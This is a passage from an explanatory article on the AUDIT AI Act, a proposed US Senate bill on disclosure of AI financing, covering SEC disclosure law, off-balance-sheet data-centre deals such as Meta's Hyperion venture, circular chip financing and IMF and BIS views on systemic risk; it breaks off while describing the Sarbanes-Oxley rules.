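# The AUDIT AI Act: a US Senate bill on disclosure of AI financing, oversight and risk

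## What the bill proposes and the disclosure system it would add to

The AUDIT AI Act (Advancing Uniform Disclosure of Investments and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence Act) is a United States Senate bill that would make companies tell investors more about how they pay for artificial intelligence, how they oversee it and what could go wrong with it. Democrats Mark Warner of Virginia and Angela Alsobrooks of Maryland and Republicans John Kennedy of Louisiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota introduced it on 19 November 2026. All four sit on the Senate Banking Committee, according to *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals* (Faisal, 2026). The committee handles legislation on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that decides what companies with publicly traded securities must tell investors.

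Companies would have no obligations under the bill until both chambers passed it, the president signed it and the SEC wrote the rules, which it would have 180 days to do. The released draft had no Senate bill number, according to Faisal.

The Indian news agency IANS describes five parts of the bill in *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026). Public companies outside the financial sector would have to identify, in their annual and quarterly reports and offering documents, the entities and arrangements through which they finance AI infrastructure. Companies would also have to disclose whether they have an AI governance policy and a board committee that oversees AI, and explain why if they do not. Companies with significant AI exposure would add a standard section on AI risks to their annual reports. The SEC would study whether financial reporting adequately captures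 AI research, infrastructure and revenue. It would also report every year on how automated investment strategies affect securities prices and market efficiency.

The SEC would carry out the study and write the yearly report, and neither would require anything new of companies. The provisions that do apply to companies would only require them to describe what they had done, as most American securities law does. They would not limit how much companies borrow, whom they borrow from, or how many data centres they finance.

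### How companies report to investors in the United States

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress chose to let companies sell almost any investment, provided they described it truthfully. It rejected the approach of several states, where officials judged which investments were sound enough to sell. The Securities Act of 1933 covers disclosure at the time of sale. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and requires companies to keep reporting afterwards.

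A company must report if it lists its shares or bonds on a national exchange or has sold securities to the public in a registered offering. A company that has done neither must still report once it has more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares held by 2,000 holders, or by 500 holders who are not "accredited" (roughly, people without the income or wealth that the SEC treats as a sign that they can look after themselves). Before the JOBS Act of 2012, the threshold was 500 holders of any kind, so large private companies can now go longer without reporting. Anthropic, the AI developer whose record share sale Faisal mentions, had to report only once it went public in November 2026. A company that exists to own a single data centre, with a few owners and loans from private lenders, ordinarily meets none of these tests and files nothing. Outsiders must usually look for information about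 it in the filings of a larger public company that has a stake in it or has made promises to it.

The main filing is the annual report, Form 10-K. A company uses it to describe its business and risks, give management's account of the year and of what might change, and present financial statements checked by an outside auditor. The quarterly report, Form 10-Q, is shorter, contains unaudited figures and updates the 10-K. A company that wants to sell new securities to the public also files a registration statement, whose main part is the prospectus that buyers receive. Established companies can fill much of that document by referring to their latest 10-K and 10-Q, so buyers of a new bond in June may rely partly on a paragraph written for the annual report in February.

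Two sets of SEC rules govern the contents of company filings. Regulation S-X covers the financial statements, and Regulation S-K lists nearly everything else item by item, including the business description, risk factors, and management's discussion of results. The bill's requirements for companies would most naturally become new items in Regulation S-K.

Much of the list covers only what is "material", so the scope of disclosure depends heavily on how that word is defined. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, or would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. No fixed percentage determines materiality. SEC staff warned companies in 1999 that they could use the accountants' habit of ignoring anything under 5% as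 a first step, but never as the whole analysis.

For events that may never happen, the Court added a second test in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had denied being in merger talks. The company must weigh both the probability of the event and its size. Suppose a company has promised lenders $10 billion if a data centre loses its value, and the chance of having to pay is one in twenty. Multiplying the two gives $500 million, which is 0.5% of annual profit for a company that earns $100 billion a year and 50% for one that earns $1 billion. Courts balance the two factors rather than multiplying them, but the calculation shows how two companies could make the same promise and reasonably reach opposite conclusions about disclosing it, so that an investor would find it in only one company's filings. A rule that explicitly covered such promises would make disclosure more consistent,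 though how much would depend on how far the SEC's wording still left the judgement to companies.

American law does not generally require companies to disclose every material fact. A company must disclose a fact when a rule requires it, or when silence would make something else the company has said misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), shareholders complained that a company's reports had left out an upcoming change in shipping-fuel rules that threatened one of its businesses. The Supreme Court held unanimously that they could not sue over silence alone under the part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements. They had to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The SEC can still act when a company omits something a rule requires. The law is stricter for registration statements. If a company leaves out a material fact that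 the rules require there, buyers can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

The AUDIT AI Act's specific requirement could make companies address a subject they can now leave out of their disclosures, which the general idea of materiality cannot do. IANS reports that the bill also covers offering documents, which would expose companies to the stricter liability that applies to those documents.

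Different bodies write statutes, SEC rules and accounting standards, which people reading about the bill can easily confuse. Congress writes statutes, usually in broad terms. The SEC's commissioners adopt rules by majority vote, normally after publishing a draft and taking comments, and companies' lawyers work mostly from those rules. For example, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required public companies to publish the ratio between the chief executive's pay and that of the median employee. The SEC decided which foreign workers a company could leave out of the count and whether it could use a sample to find the median. The AUDIT AI Act would divide the work in a similar way. IANS reports that the SEC would determine further details of the financing disclosures, which might include ownership stakes, debt levels and major counterparties.

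The SEC has the legal power to set accounting rules for public companies, but for decades it has left most of that work to the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private non-profit body. FASB's standards determine whether a company must count another entity's debts as its own. The bill would order a study of accounting but would not itself change these standards. A company could therefore be required under the new law to name a data-centre venture in its 10-K and still properly leave that venture's debt off its balance sheet.

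### The sponsors' case

Sen. Mark Warner argues that AI investment has grown faster than the information available about it. In a statement quoted by IANS, he said investors and policymakers "deserve to know where that money is going", how companies are financing the deals and what the risks are. The sponsors say that when a company builds through joint ventures, separate investment entities and long contracts, outsiders have trouble working out how much it stands to lose. Warner also spoke to Politico, which broke the story, about companies that finance their own customers. The headline of Politico's article, as listed on the *Artificial Intelligence* page of Warner's office, opens with "Systemic risk", his term for the danger that a setback in AI investment would spread through the economy.

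That is a reason to investigate the danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is large. Warner's complaint is that nobody can tell. The argument is sound, but it leaves open whether public filings are the right way to get this information and whether companies are withholding anything that investors would use.

Some evidence from before the bill fits the sponsors' view that companies choose the flattering parts when they decide what to say about AI. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 AI-related filings on Form 8-K, which companies use to report significant events between their regular reports. About two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. This evidence is limited, because companies use the 8-K to pass on press releases as well as to report trouble, which explains some of the positive tone, and the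 count does not cover what the same companies put in their 10-Ks.

Like the bill, Strauss and colleagues proposed a standing AI section in the 10-K, covering strategy, governance, risk and dependencies. But they put materiality first, asking the SEC to explain what makes an AI risk material. They also wanted a separate 8-K item for AI incidents, enforcement against companies that exaggerate their use of AI, and a reversal of the 2012 changes that let large private firms stay out of public reporting. Neither IANS nor Faisal mentions an incident item or a change to the private-company thresholds among the bill's provisions. By their accounts, the disclosure rules would still not cover an AI developer that stayed private, however much it borrowed.

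Two former SEC officials endorsed the bill in the sponsors' release. Robert Jackson, a law professor who served as a commissioner from 2018 to 2020, said that "Ordinary investors deserve to know who is behind the systemic shifts" that AI will bring and how those people are paying for it, as quoted by Faisal. Paul Munter was the SEC's chief accountant, who advises the commission on accounting and auditing and deals with FASB on its behalf. His support carries some weight on the accounting study in particular, since his former office would be the natural place to do the work.

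Warner has made most of the public statements about the bill. Neither IANS nor Faisal quotes Kennedy, Rounds or Alsobrooks on it, so the Republican reasons for supporting it have to be inferred from what Kennedy and Rounds, the two Republicans, have done on related issues.

Kennedy's record is closer to this bill than Rounds's. In December 2023 Kennedy and Warner introduced the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which addressed AI-generated content that could disrupt financial markets. In *Warner, Kennedy Introduce Legislation to Require Financial Regulators to Respond* (2023), Kennedy argued that "AI is moving quickly" and that the law should too. Rounds has been more permissive about AI in finance. PYMNTS's *Senator Reintroduces Bill to Create AI Regulatory Sandbox for Financial Services* describes a Rounds bill under which financial firms could try out AI tools without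 risking penalties, as long as they satisfied conditions on transparency, safety and national security. A senator who would trade lighter supervision for openness can consistently support a disclosure bill, since it regulates what companies reveal and not how they invest. This is an inference from Rounds's other work, however, and a Republican colleague could object that the existing materiality standard is sufficient and that every new disclosure item costs money and invites lawsuits.

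Alsobrooks has spoken about AI mainly from the perspective of people who use it or are affected by its decisions, rather than that of shareholders. In June 2026, the senator said that small businesses, workers and families applying for loans must be able to trust the systems they use, according to a release from Sen. Alsobrooks's office (2026).

### Where the bill came from

On 21 July 2026, four months before the AUDIT AI Act, Warner published a legislative agenda called "A Framework for America's AI Future". *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes its six new bills, which covered data centres, AI agents that act for consumers, AI-generated sexual abuse images, a fund for displaced workers, doctoral training, and mandatory security testing of the most advanced models. The AUDIT AI Act was not among them. The most similar was the Data Center Tax Accountability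 and Disclosure Act, which would require large AI data centres to publish their energy and water consumption, emissions and backup generation. These disclosures would be useful to people who live near a data centre, but the bill would not require disclosure of who lent the money to build it.

Warner had already argued for legislating early in the speech that accompanied the agenda, which his office published as *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026). He said that Congress had "largely stood on the sidelines" while social media changed the country, and should not wait again until the problems were obvious. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reported that he had made AI a defining issue of his re-election race in Virginia, a state central to the arguments over data centres. The disclosure bill, though, came two weeks after the November election,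 too late for the campaign.

A closer precursor is the Warner and Kennedy bill of 2023. The two senators reintroduced it on 6 August 2026, as planned in the July agenda, and the Senate referred the new *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026) to the Banking Committee that day. It would give new duties to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, the panel of federal regulators that Congress created after the 2008 crisis to watch for threats to the whole financial system. Augusta Free Press reported that, under the earlier version, the council would coordinate the regulators' response to AI threats, including deepfakes and trading algorithms, and look for gaps in existing rules. The AUDIT AI Act's yearly report on automated trading covers some of the same risks but gives the task to the SEC. The older bill does not address how companies pay for AI.

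Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, had already shown a similar interest. On 11 June 2026 she and Richard Blumenthal, another Democrat, introduced the AI Bubble Transparency Act. Their announcement, *Ahead of Committee Hearing on AI and the American Dream* (2026), criticised "shadowy forms of debt and balance sheet magic" in technology companies' building programmes. Under their bill, the Office of Financial Research, a data-gathering office inside the Treasury, would collect information from financial companies about their exposure to AI. Under the AUDIT AI Act, non-financial companies would instead disclose financing in public filings. The two bills would complement each other reasonably well. A regulator with only the lenders' data might see that several institutions had lent to the same data-centre venture but miss a technology company's promise to cover the venture's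 losses. A shareholder might find that promise in the company's 10-K but not know who else was exposed.

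## How AI data centres are financed outside a company's own accounts

The Warren and Warner bills both respond to a change in how technology companies pay for data centres. The largest companies used to build them out of their own profits. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) found that by 2025 the plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had grown too large for that. The three economists work at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own and use for research and banking. Selling new shares was unattractive because it dilutes existing owners and AI share prices swing widely, so the companies borrowed. They sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to the BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), and those bonds appear on their balance sheets. They also began arranging for someone else to borrow the money.

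### How a typical deal works

The arrangement starts with a new legal entity, usually a joint venture or a special purpose vehicle (SPV), which is an entity created for one task, such as owning and borrowing against a single data centre. The technology company takes a minority stake, and an investment fund puts in cash for the rest. Together they cover a small part of the cost, and the entity borrows the remainder. It usually does this by selling debt privately to a few large investors, which means it does not have to register the sale with the SEC. The lenders have a claim on the building and its income, but not on the technology company's other assets unless the contract adds one.

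The entity then builds the data centre, often with the technology company managing the work. When the site is ready, the company rents it, and the rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt. The company pays rent over many years instead of a large sum at the start, and most of the debt stays off its balance sheet.

The rent protects the lenders only while the tenant stays, so lenders who will wait more than 20 years for their money would like a lease of the same length. The tenant prefers a shorter lease, partly because it can't know how much computing it will need in 2040. A shorter lease also means a smaller liability in its accounts. Once a lease begins, the tenant must record a liability for the rent it has committed to pay, but generally not for renewals that it may well decline.

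A residual value guarantee settles the conflict. The company promises to pay the shortfall if it leaves and the site is then worth less than an agreed sum. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *AI债务风险比想象更高！科技巨头3000亿美元“表外担保”暗藏在脚注里* (2026) put the guarantees that American technology companies had given for AI data centres and chips in the previous year at up to $300 billion, most of which the companies had not recorded as debt.

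BIS staff call these arrangements "shadow borrowing" because the obligations are economically close to debt. The term fits less well when a company can end its lease after four years and owe nothing, because the investors then bear much of the risk and the rent is not very different from the rent on an office. If the company has also guaranteed the building's value, it keeps most of the risk that a borrower would carry.

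### Who has to count the debt

Consolidation means including another entity's assets and debts in a company's own accounts. For an ordinary business the rule is simple, and whoever holds most of the voting shares consolidates it. Votes are a poor guide when contracts have fixed most of an entity's decisions in advance, or when the owners have put in so little money that other people would bear the losses. Accountants call such an entity a variable interest entity (VIE) and apply a test with two conditions:

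- The company has the power to direct the activities that most significantly affect the entity's economic performance.
- The company must absorb losses, or may receive gains, that could be significant to the entity.

A company consolidates the entity only if it meets both conditions, which make it the "primary beneficiary". It must then consolidate even if it owns only a fifth of the entity.

FASB wrote the first version of this rule in 2003, after Enron had used partnerships to hide debts and losses. That version was based mainly on who would bear most of the expected losses. After the 2008 financial crisis, FASB rewrote the rule and made control of the most important decisions a condition for including the debt. A company can therefore carry a large share of a data centre's risk and still leave the debt out of its accounts if it doesn't control those decisions. They could be about building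 the site, running it or finding the next tenant, and the accountants' judgment of which matter most may determine where billions of dollars of debt appear.

The venture's debt may not appear in full in any public company's accounts. An investment fund normally reports the market value of its stake and doesn't add the venture's debts to its own. The venture is private, so it usually doesn't file public accounts.

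### A worked example

In this invented example, a technology company and a fund build a data centre for $10 billion. Lenders provide $8 billion, the fund $1.6 billion and the company $0.4 billion, which gives the company 20% of the equity. On the day the building is finished, the company's accounts would include the following.

| In the company's accounts | Without consolidation | With consolidation |
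|---|---|---|
| Data centre | – | $10 billion |
| Investment in the venture | $0.4 billion | – |
| Debt | – | $8 billion |
| Outside owners' share | – | $1.6 billion |
| Company's own equity in the project | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |

If the company has $49.6 billion of other assets and $10 billion of other debt, its debt is 20% of its assets without consolidation and about 30% with it. That difference could affect its credit rating. The company's legal position is the same in both columns because consolidation would not make it liable to the venture's lenders. The table leaves out the lease, which would add a liability to the first column once the company moved in.

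Suppose the company has guaranteed that the site will be worth at least $6 billion. It later decides not to renew its lease, and the venture has repaid none of its debt. The company owes nothing under the guarantee if the site is then worth $7 billion, but if the site is worth $3 billion, it owes the $3 billion difference.

The lenders then collect $3 billion from the site and $3 billion from the guarantee, and lose $2 billion of the $8 billion they lent. The owners' stakes are worthless. Of the $7 billion fall in the site's value, the company bears $3.4 billion, the lenders $2 billion and the fund $1.6 billion. The company bears almost half of the loss after putting up 4% of the money. Without consolidation, its balance sheet would have shown an investment of $0.4 billion until the guarantee payment became probable.

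### Meta's Hyperion venture

On 21 October 2025, Meta announced the best-known deal of this kind, a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital to develop the Hyperion data-centre campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana (Meta, 2025). Development costs are about $27 billion. Blue Owl is an investment firm that specialises in private lending and property. Its funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, and the funds contributed about $7 billion in cash. The venture paid about $3 billion to Meta, which manages the construction and the property.

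Part of Blue Owl's money came from debt sold privately to PIMCO, a large bond investor, and others. *“消失”的万亿债务* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, put the borrowing at $27.3 billion, more than the Blue Owl funds' 80% share of the development costs, which would be about $21.6 billion. Interest is due for years before any rent arrives, which may explain some of the gap. The bonds run for about 24 years, according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026).

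Meta will rent the whole campus. According to a footnote in its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter, the leases start in 2029 with an initial term of four years, for which Meta has committed about $12.31 billion. Meta can extend them to a total of 20 years, which would take them to 2049, roughly when the bonds mature. The rent it has committed to so far is less than half of the debt.

The guarantee covers much of the rest. It applies for the first 16 years of operation and has a threshold of about $28 billion, which falls over time. If Meta ends or doesn't renew a lease, and certain other conditions are met, it must pay any shortfall between that property's value and its share of the threshold. Meta has recorded no liability for this because it doesn't consider a payment probable.

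At the start, the guarantee is slightly larger than the debt. It covers Hyperion's bondholders for nearly everything, as long as Meta can pay and the conditions hold, whereas the lenders in the invented example had cover for only $6 billion of their $8 billion. This helps explain why the rating agency S&P gave the bonds an A+, according to 金融界, one step below Meta's own AA-. Investors who buy the bonds are lending largely on the strength of Meta's credit, so "shadow borrowing" is a fair description here.

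Meta does not consolidate the venture because it has concluded that it lacks power over the decisions that most affect the venture's performance. According to its footnote, these are decisions about remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties.

There is a reasonable argument for this view. While Meta is the tenant, contracts fix most of the venture's income, and how well the site is managed changes little. The large gains and losses come after Meta leaves, when someone has to find a new tenant or a buyer. But Meta alone chooses whether to leave. Meta is also the partner with experience of running data centres, as GMT8 Press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) pointed out, while Blue Owl is an investment company. If the site fetched a low price after Meta left, Meta would bear most of the loss through the guarantee,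 so it is odd to treat the remarketing as mostly Blue Owl's responsibility. The rule does allow that result, since it treats power and exposure as separate tests.

Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated* (2026) reports that Meta's auditor, EY, marked the decision as a "key audit matter", and describes this as a rare warning. The label identifies a judgement the auditor found especially difficult. It does not mean the auditor thought the accounts were wrong.

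Even consolidation might not have put all of the bonds on Meta's balance sheet. An entity on Blue Owl's side of the joint venture sold them, so the outcome would depend on whether Meta had to consolidate only the joint venture or that entity as well.

Meta put its investment in the venture at $2.37 billion on 31 March 2026 and its maximum possible loss at $45.99 billion, the sum of the investment, the committed rent, future contributions and the full guarantee. Meta would lose that much only if the campus became worthless. It could afford the loss, since it held about $81 billion in cash and marketable securities on that date and had brought in $32 billion from operations in the previous three months. One such venture doesn't endanger Meta, but several might matter more. In March 2026 Meta approved a plan to contribute another $1.48 billion of land and unfinished buildings to a third party,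 again to develop data centres together.

### When suppliers finance their customers

Nvidia makes most of the specialised chips in AI data centres. Faisal reported that Warner had singled out Nvidia among the businesses whose financial risks would be scrutinised under the bill. The concern is circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that uses the money to buy the supplier's products.

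CoreWeave fills data centres with Nvidia chips and rents out the computing power. In September 2025 it disclosed in an SEC filing that Nvidia had placed an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion. The order requires Nvidia, until April 2032, to buy any capacity CoreWeave can't sell to other customers. Nvidia also owned shares in CoreWeave. Lenders are more willing to finance a data centre with a guaranteed buyer for its capacity, and CoreWeave spends much of what it borrows on Nvidia chips.

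Chipmakers have since made similar promises on a larger scale. In 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced a plan with six financial institutions to attract more than $500 billion of outside capital, according to 虎嗅网. Nvidia would support the residual value of the equipment. Broadcom, which makes chips that Google designs, has given about $29 billion of support to an SPV that buys these chips and leases them to Anthropic, according to 金融界. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged the first $35 billion of loans. If Anthropic stopped paying, the SPV would lease the chips to someone else or sell them, and Broadcom would cover any remaining shortfall.

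Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers have financed their customers for decades, and suppliers have some advantages over banks as lenders. Nvidia can judge better than a bank who is ordering chips, how heavily customers use the chips they have, and how its next product will affect the value of the old ones. If demand is strong and customers are only short of cash, Nvidia's support gets useful data centres built sooner, and Nvidia earns a return on its shares in those customers as well as on its sales.

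The objection is that outsiders can no longer treat the supplier's sales as evidence of demand. In another invented example, a chipmaker invests $1 billion in a customer, which spends all of it on chips that cost $300 million to make. The chipmaker reports $1 billion of revenue and $700 million of gross profit. Its cash has fallen by the $300 million it spent on production, and in return it holds shares whose value depends on the customer's success. If the customer fails, the chipmaker loses both the investment and the future orders. Telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent suffered such losses around 2001, when customers they had lent to went bankrupt and stopped buying.

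The risk depends on the customer's other sources of money. A customer with many paying users could have bought the chips anyway, but one that gets most of its revenue from other companies in the same circle may not survive when one of them cuts its spending.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and monitors the world's financial system, has tried to measure the practice. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes a review of 14 circular transactions since 2023. These involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. More than two-thirds of the funding was debt, so lenders have a large stake in whether customers meet their commitments. If one important customer struggled, suppliers would have to cut their revenue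 forecasts, and the debt behind the deals would lose value.

### How much money is involved

The most widely quoted total comes from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which examined the financial statements of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. According to Telecompaper's *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants*, Nikkei counted $1.65 trillion of off-balance-sheet liabilities, eight times as much as about four years earlier and more than the roughly $1.35 trillion of debt the companies reported. In August 2026, 虎嗅网 reported $2.13 trillion for the same companies.

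Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt*, compared the practice to the one that brought down Enron, while noting that it is legal. The comparison goes too far because Enron misled investors about its partnerships, whereas Nikkei found its numbers in the companies' published statements. "Debt" also goes too far, because the total includes long-term commitments to rent data centres and buy chips and servers. A company that has ordered servers for next year has to pay for them, but it hasn't borrowed anything, and it will get the servers when it pays.

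Leases are closer to debt. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026), the rating agency Moody's counted $969 billion of future data-centre lease payments at the five largest American operators at the end of 2025. Of that, $662 billion was for leases that had not yet begun and so did not appear on balance sheets. 虎嗅网 put the equivalent figure at $831 billion by August. If the two counts used similar methods, the amount for leases not yet begun grew by a quarter in well under a year. Most of these leases will appear on balance sheets when the buildings open.

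On 31 March 2026, Meta alone had $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet begun and $237.67 billion of other contracts it could not cancel, mostly for cloud computing, servers and data centres. Together, these commitments came to nearly three times the liabilities on its balance sheet. Meta added about $24 billion more in April. One unusual contract may require it to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, minus whatever the provider sells to others. Nvidia has made a similar promise to CoreWeave.

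These totals overlap, so adding them together would count some obligations twice. Part of the $300 billion of guarantees, for instance, protects buildings that also appear in the lease figures. The totals also do not show how much a company would lose in a downturn, which depends on how easily it could leave each contract and how much the buildings and chips would then sell for. Chips lose value much faster than buildings, so a guarantee on a rack of processors is riskier than one of the same size on a campus with a power connection.

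### How far a loss could spread

If AI brings in much less revenue than expected and technology companies stop renewing their leases, the first losses would fall on the ventures' owners and on the companies that gave guarantees. Where the guarantee is as generous as Hyperion's, the technology company's shareholders would bear most of the loss and the lenders very little. Where it is smaller, or the guarantor can't pay, the loss would reach the lenders.

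Many of those lenders are private credit funds, which lend directly to businesses with money from large investors. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from different countries, lists insurers and pension funds among these investors. Pensions could therefore depend slightly on whether a technology company renews its lease on a data centre. Some of the firms that manage the funds also own insurers. Banks also lend, mostly through credit lines to the funds and to the data-centre vehicles.

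One failure would have little effect on a well-diversified investor. In the invented example, the lenders lost a quarter of their money, so an insurer with $100 billion of investments, 1% of it in that debt, would lose $250 million, or 0.25% of the total. Such losses would threaten insurers only if many data centres failed together. That might well happen, because the data centres serve the same industry and a glut of computing power would lower the value of all of them at once. The guarantees would also fall due together, when the companies behind them were earning less.

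Investors' reactions could add to the damage. Vamvakidis and Wu point out that pension funds and insurers hold more hard-to-sell assets than they used to and rely more on the same asset managers, which raises the risk that many of them sell at once. Some private credit funds have promised to lend on demand, and borrowers would probably ask for the money just when the funds were short of cash. In the spring of 2026, when investors were already nervous, Blue Owl, Apollo, Blackstone and others limited withdrawals from private credit funds, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*, although the IMF expected the effect on the wider system to be contained.

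IANS pointed out that Warner's fear of systemic risk is not a finding that a collapse is imminent. Economists at the BIS and the IMF spent much of 2026 trying to judge how far a setback could spread.

In January Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks to the economy and the financial system "moderate". Private credit funds had lent AI-related companies more than $200 billion, almost 8% of all their loans, but such loans made up only about 5% of the average fund's lending. American investment in data centres and chip factories was about 1% of GDP, similar to the shale oil boom of the 2010s and half the rise in technology investment during the dot-com boom. Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s was more than five times as large relative to its economy. But growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after past investment booms ended, and it slowed most after the dot-com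 boom, which was fairly small.

Aldasoro and colleagues also found that private credit funds charged AI companies an interest margin of 6.2 percentage points, almost the same as the 6.1 they charged other borrowers. Lenders were treating AI companies as ordinary risks, while share prices reflected shareholders' expectations of exceptional profits. The economists concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were expecting too much.

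The lending figures from Aldasoro and colleagues probably miss part of the market that worries Warner. They cover direct loans averaging $169 million each, whereas Hyperion raised $27.3 billion through a bond sale, equal to more than an eighth of the total lending in the figures. Aldasoro and colleagues warned that some financing structures might hide debt by moving it off the balance sheet.

In its stability report of April 2026, the IMF noted that AI companies relied increasingly on circular financing, but wrote that the effect on financial stability "appears modest currently". At a press briefing that month, IMF officials described insurers' and pension funds' total holdings of private credit as "fairly manageable to date" (*Press Briefing Transcript*, 2026).

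By October the IMF was more concerned. Vamvakidis and Wu named a market correction driven by AI first among three growing risks. They also reported that in the IMF's test of a severe downturn, banks with 22% of the world's bank assets would have less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. That result measures the general weakness of banks, not their lending to AI, and the IMF still considered banks resilient overall. According to *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*, by 耿 and 刘 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, the stability report that accompanied the article concluded that the risks need not threaten the financial system by themselves but could become systemic if weaknesses in the markets amplified them.

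People in the industry cited by 虎嗅网 were less worried. They saw little chance of a repeat of 2008, because data-centre debt is small relative to GDP and American banks now borrow less and face stricter rules. They have an interest in the deals continuing, but their point about banks is strong. In 2008 banks and similar firms had funded bad mortgages with short-term loans that their lenders could withdraw within days. Most private credit funds tie up their investors' money for years, so they can usually wait out a fall in prices. The funds that limited withdrawals in 2026 were from the minority that promise investors earlier access.

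Warner's worry is reasonable, but the evidence from 2026 suggests that a serious loss for some investors is more likely than a financial crisis. There is more reason for concern as the debt grows. The IMF's October advice went further than his bill. It asked governments for more transparency, which the bill would provide, and for limits on borrowing in AI and private credit, including higher capital requirements for banks that lend heavily to those sectors.

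## What companies would have to disclose about AI financing

The AUDIT AI Act's financing provision would supply the transparency the IMF asked for. It would apply to public companies outside the financial sector. According to Faisal, they would have to identify their AI-related joint ventures, SPVs, VIEs and "other major debt arrangements". IANS says the disclosures would cover AI infrastructure entities and financing arrangements, and that the arrangements could include leases, guarantees and servicing commitments. Servicing probably means running or maintaining a site for its owner, as Meta does at Hyperion.

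The difference in wording could matter because a drug company's joint venture to design medicines with AI is "AI-related", but few people would call it AI infrastructure. IANS's version is closer to the sponsors' stated worry about data-centre debt.

Companies would disclose the information in annual reports, quarterly reports and what both accounts call "offering statements". In securities law, an offering statement is a document for share sales of up to $75 million a year. A company the size of Oracle files a registration statement instead. The sponsors presumably mean to include registration statements, since otherwise the rule would not cover the public bond sales of any large technology company.

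The SEC would settle further details, which IANS lists as ownership stakes, debt levels, major counterparties and contractual commitments. The bill would require a company to name a venture but leave the SEC to decide whether the company must also disclose how much the venture owes. Names would be of little use to investors without amounts, so the SEC's choices would matter at least as much as the text Congress passes.

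Neither account mentions a definition of AI infrastructure, a minimum size or a materiality test. The closest thing to a threshold is Faisal's word "major". Suppose a company that earns $100 billion a year has stakes in 20 ventures, each with $1 billion of debt. No single venture is likely to be material to the company, so if the rule tested each one separately, the company might not have to disclose any of them, even though together they owe $20 billion. If the rule had no threshold, the company would have to report every leased rack of servers. A dollar threshold, or a materiality test applied to all the ventures together, would avoid both problems.

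### What companies must already disclose

Companies already have to disclose a lot about deals like Hyperion. Most of these requirements come from FASB's standards for the notes to financial statements, each of which covers a different part of the deal.

A company that has an interest in a variable interest entity (VIE) but does not consolidate it must describe the entity's purpose, size, activities and financing. It must also disclose the value of that interest recorded in its accounts, the most it could lose, and any significant judgements behind its decision not to consolidate. It may combine similar entities in one disclosure if separate disclosures would not be more useful. A company with 20 similar ventures could therefore describe them all in a paragraph and a single row of figures, without naming any.

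The standard on leases requires a company to disclose a schedule of future payments for leases that have begun, and information about significant leases that have not. The standard on guarantees requires it to disclose the most it might have to pay, how long the guarantee lasts and what would trigger payment, even when the chance of paying is remote. A company therefore can't omit a large guarantee on a building's value just because it expects the building to keep that value.

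The SEC also requires a company to publish a summary of the accounts of a business it does not control if its stake passes 10% on any of several measures. One measure is the company's share of the business's assets compared with its own total assets. At 20%, the company must file full accounts for the business. Meta is so large that its share of Hyperion falls far below both levels. A company a hundredth of Meta's size with the same stake would have to publish the venture's accounts.

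Management's discussion of the year's results in the annual report must also cover the company's obligations to entities it does not consolidate, if these have or are reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances. This applies even when the company's balance sheet shows no liability. The company must also file a Form 8-K within four business days of taking on a material obligation under an off-balance-sheet arrangement.

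Quarterly reports contain less than annual reports because the SEC lets companies leave out notes that would largely repeat the annual report, as long as they report material changes. An investor who reads only the latest 10-Q may miss a guarantee that the company described in full in its annual report in February.

Someone who wants to understand a single data-centre deal may thus have to combine the notes on investments, leases, guarantees and commitments with management's discussion. Current rules do not require a company to put this information in one place. Sheri York, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, told a conference in May 2026 that data-centre financing was prompting many questions from companies and that one transaction could fall under several accounting topics. York said investors benefit when they can see how "that single transaction ties together", according to Iacone (2026),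 in *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing*.

### The rules Congress ordered after Enron

Congress passed a very similar disclosure requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, seven months after Enron went bankrupt. Enron had mentioned its partnerships in the notes to its accounts, but in language that even professional analysts struggled to follow. Section 401(a) of the act gave the SEC 180 days to write rules on off-balance-sheet arrangements, the same period that Faisal reports for the AUDIT AI Act. The rules had to make companies disclose, in every annual and quarterly report, all material arrangements that "may have" a material current or future effect on their finances.

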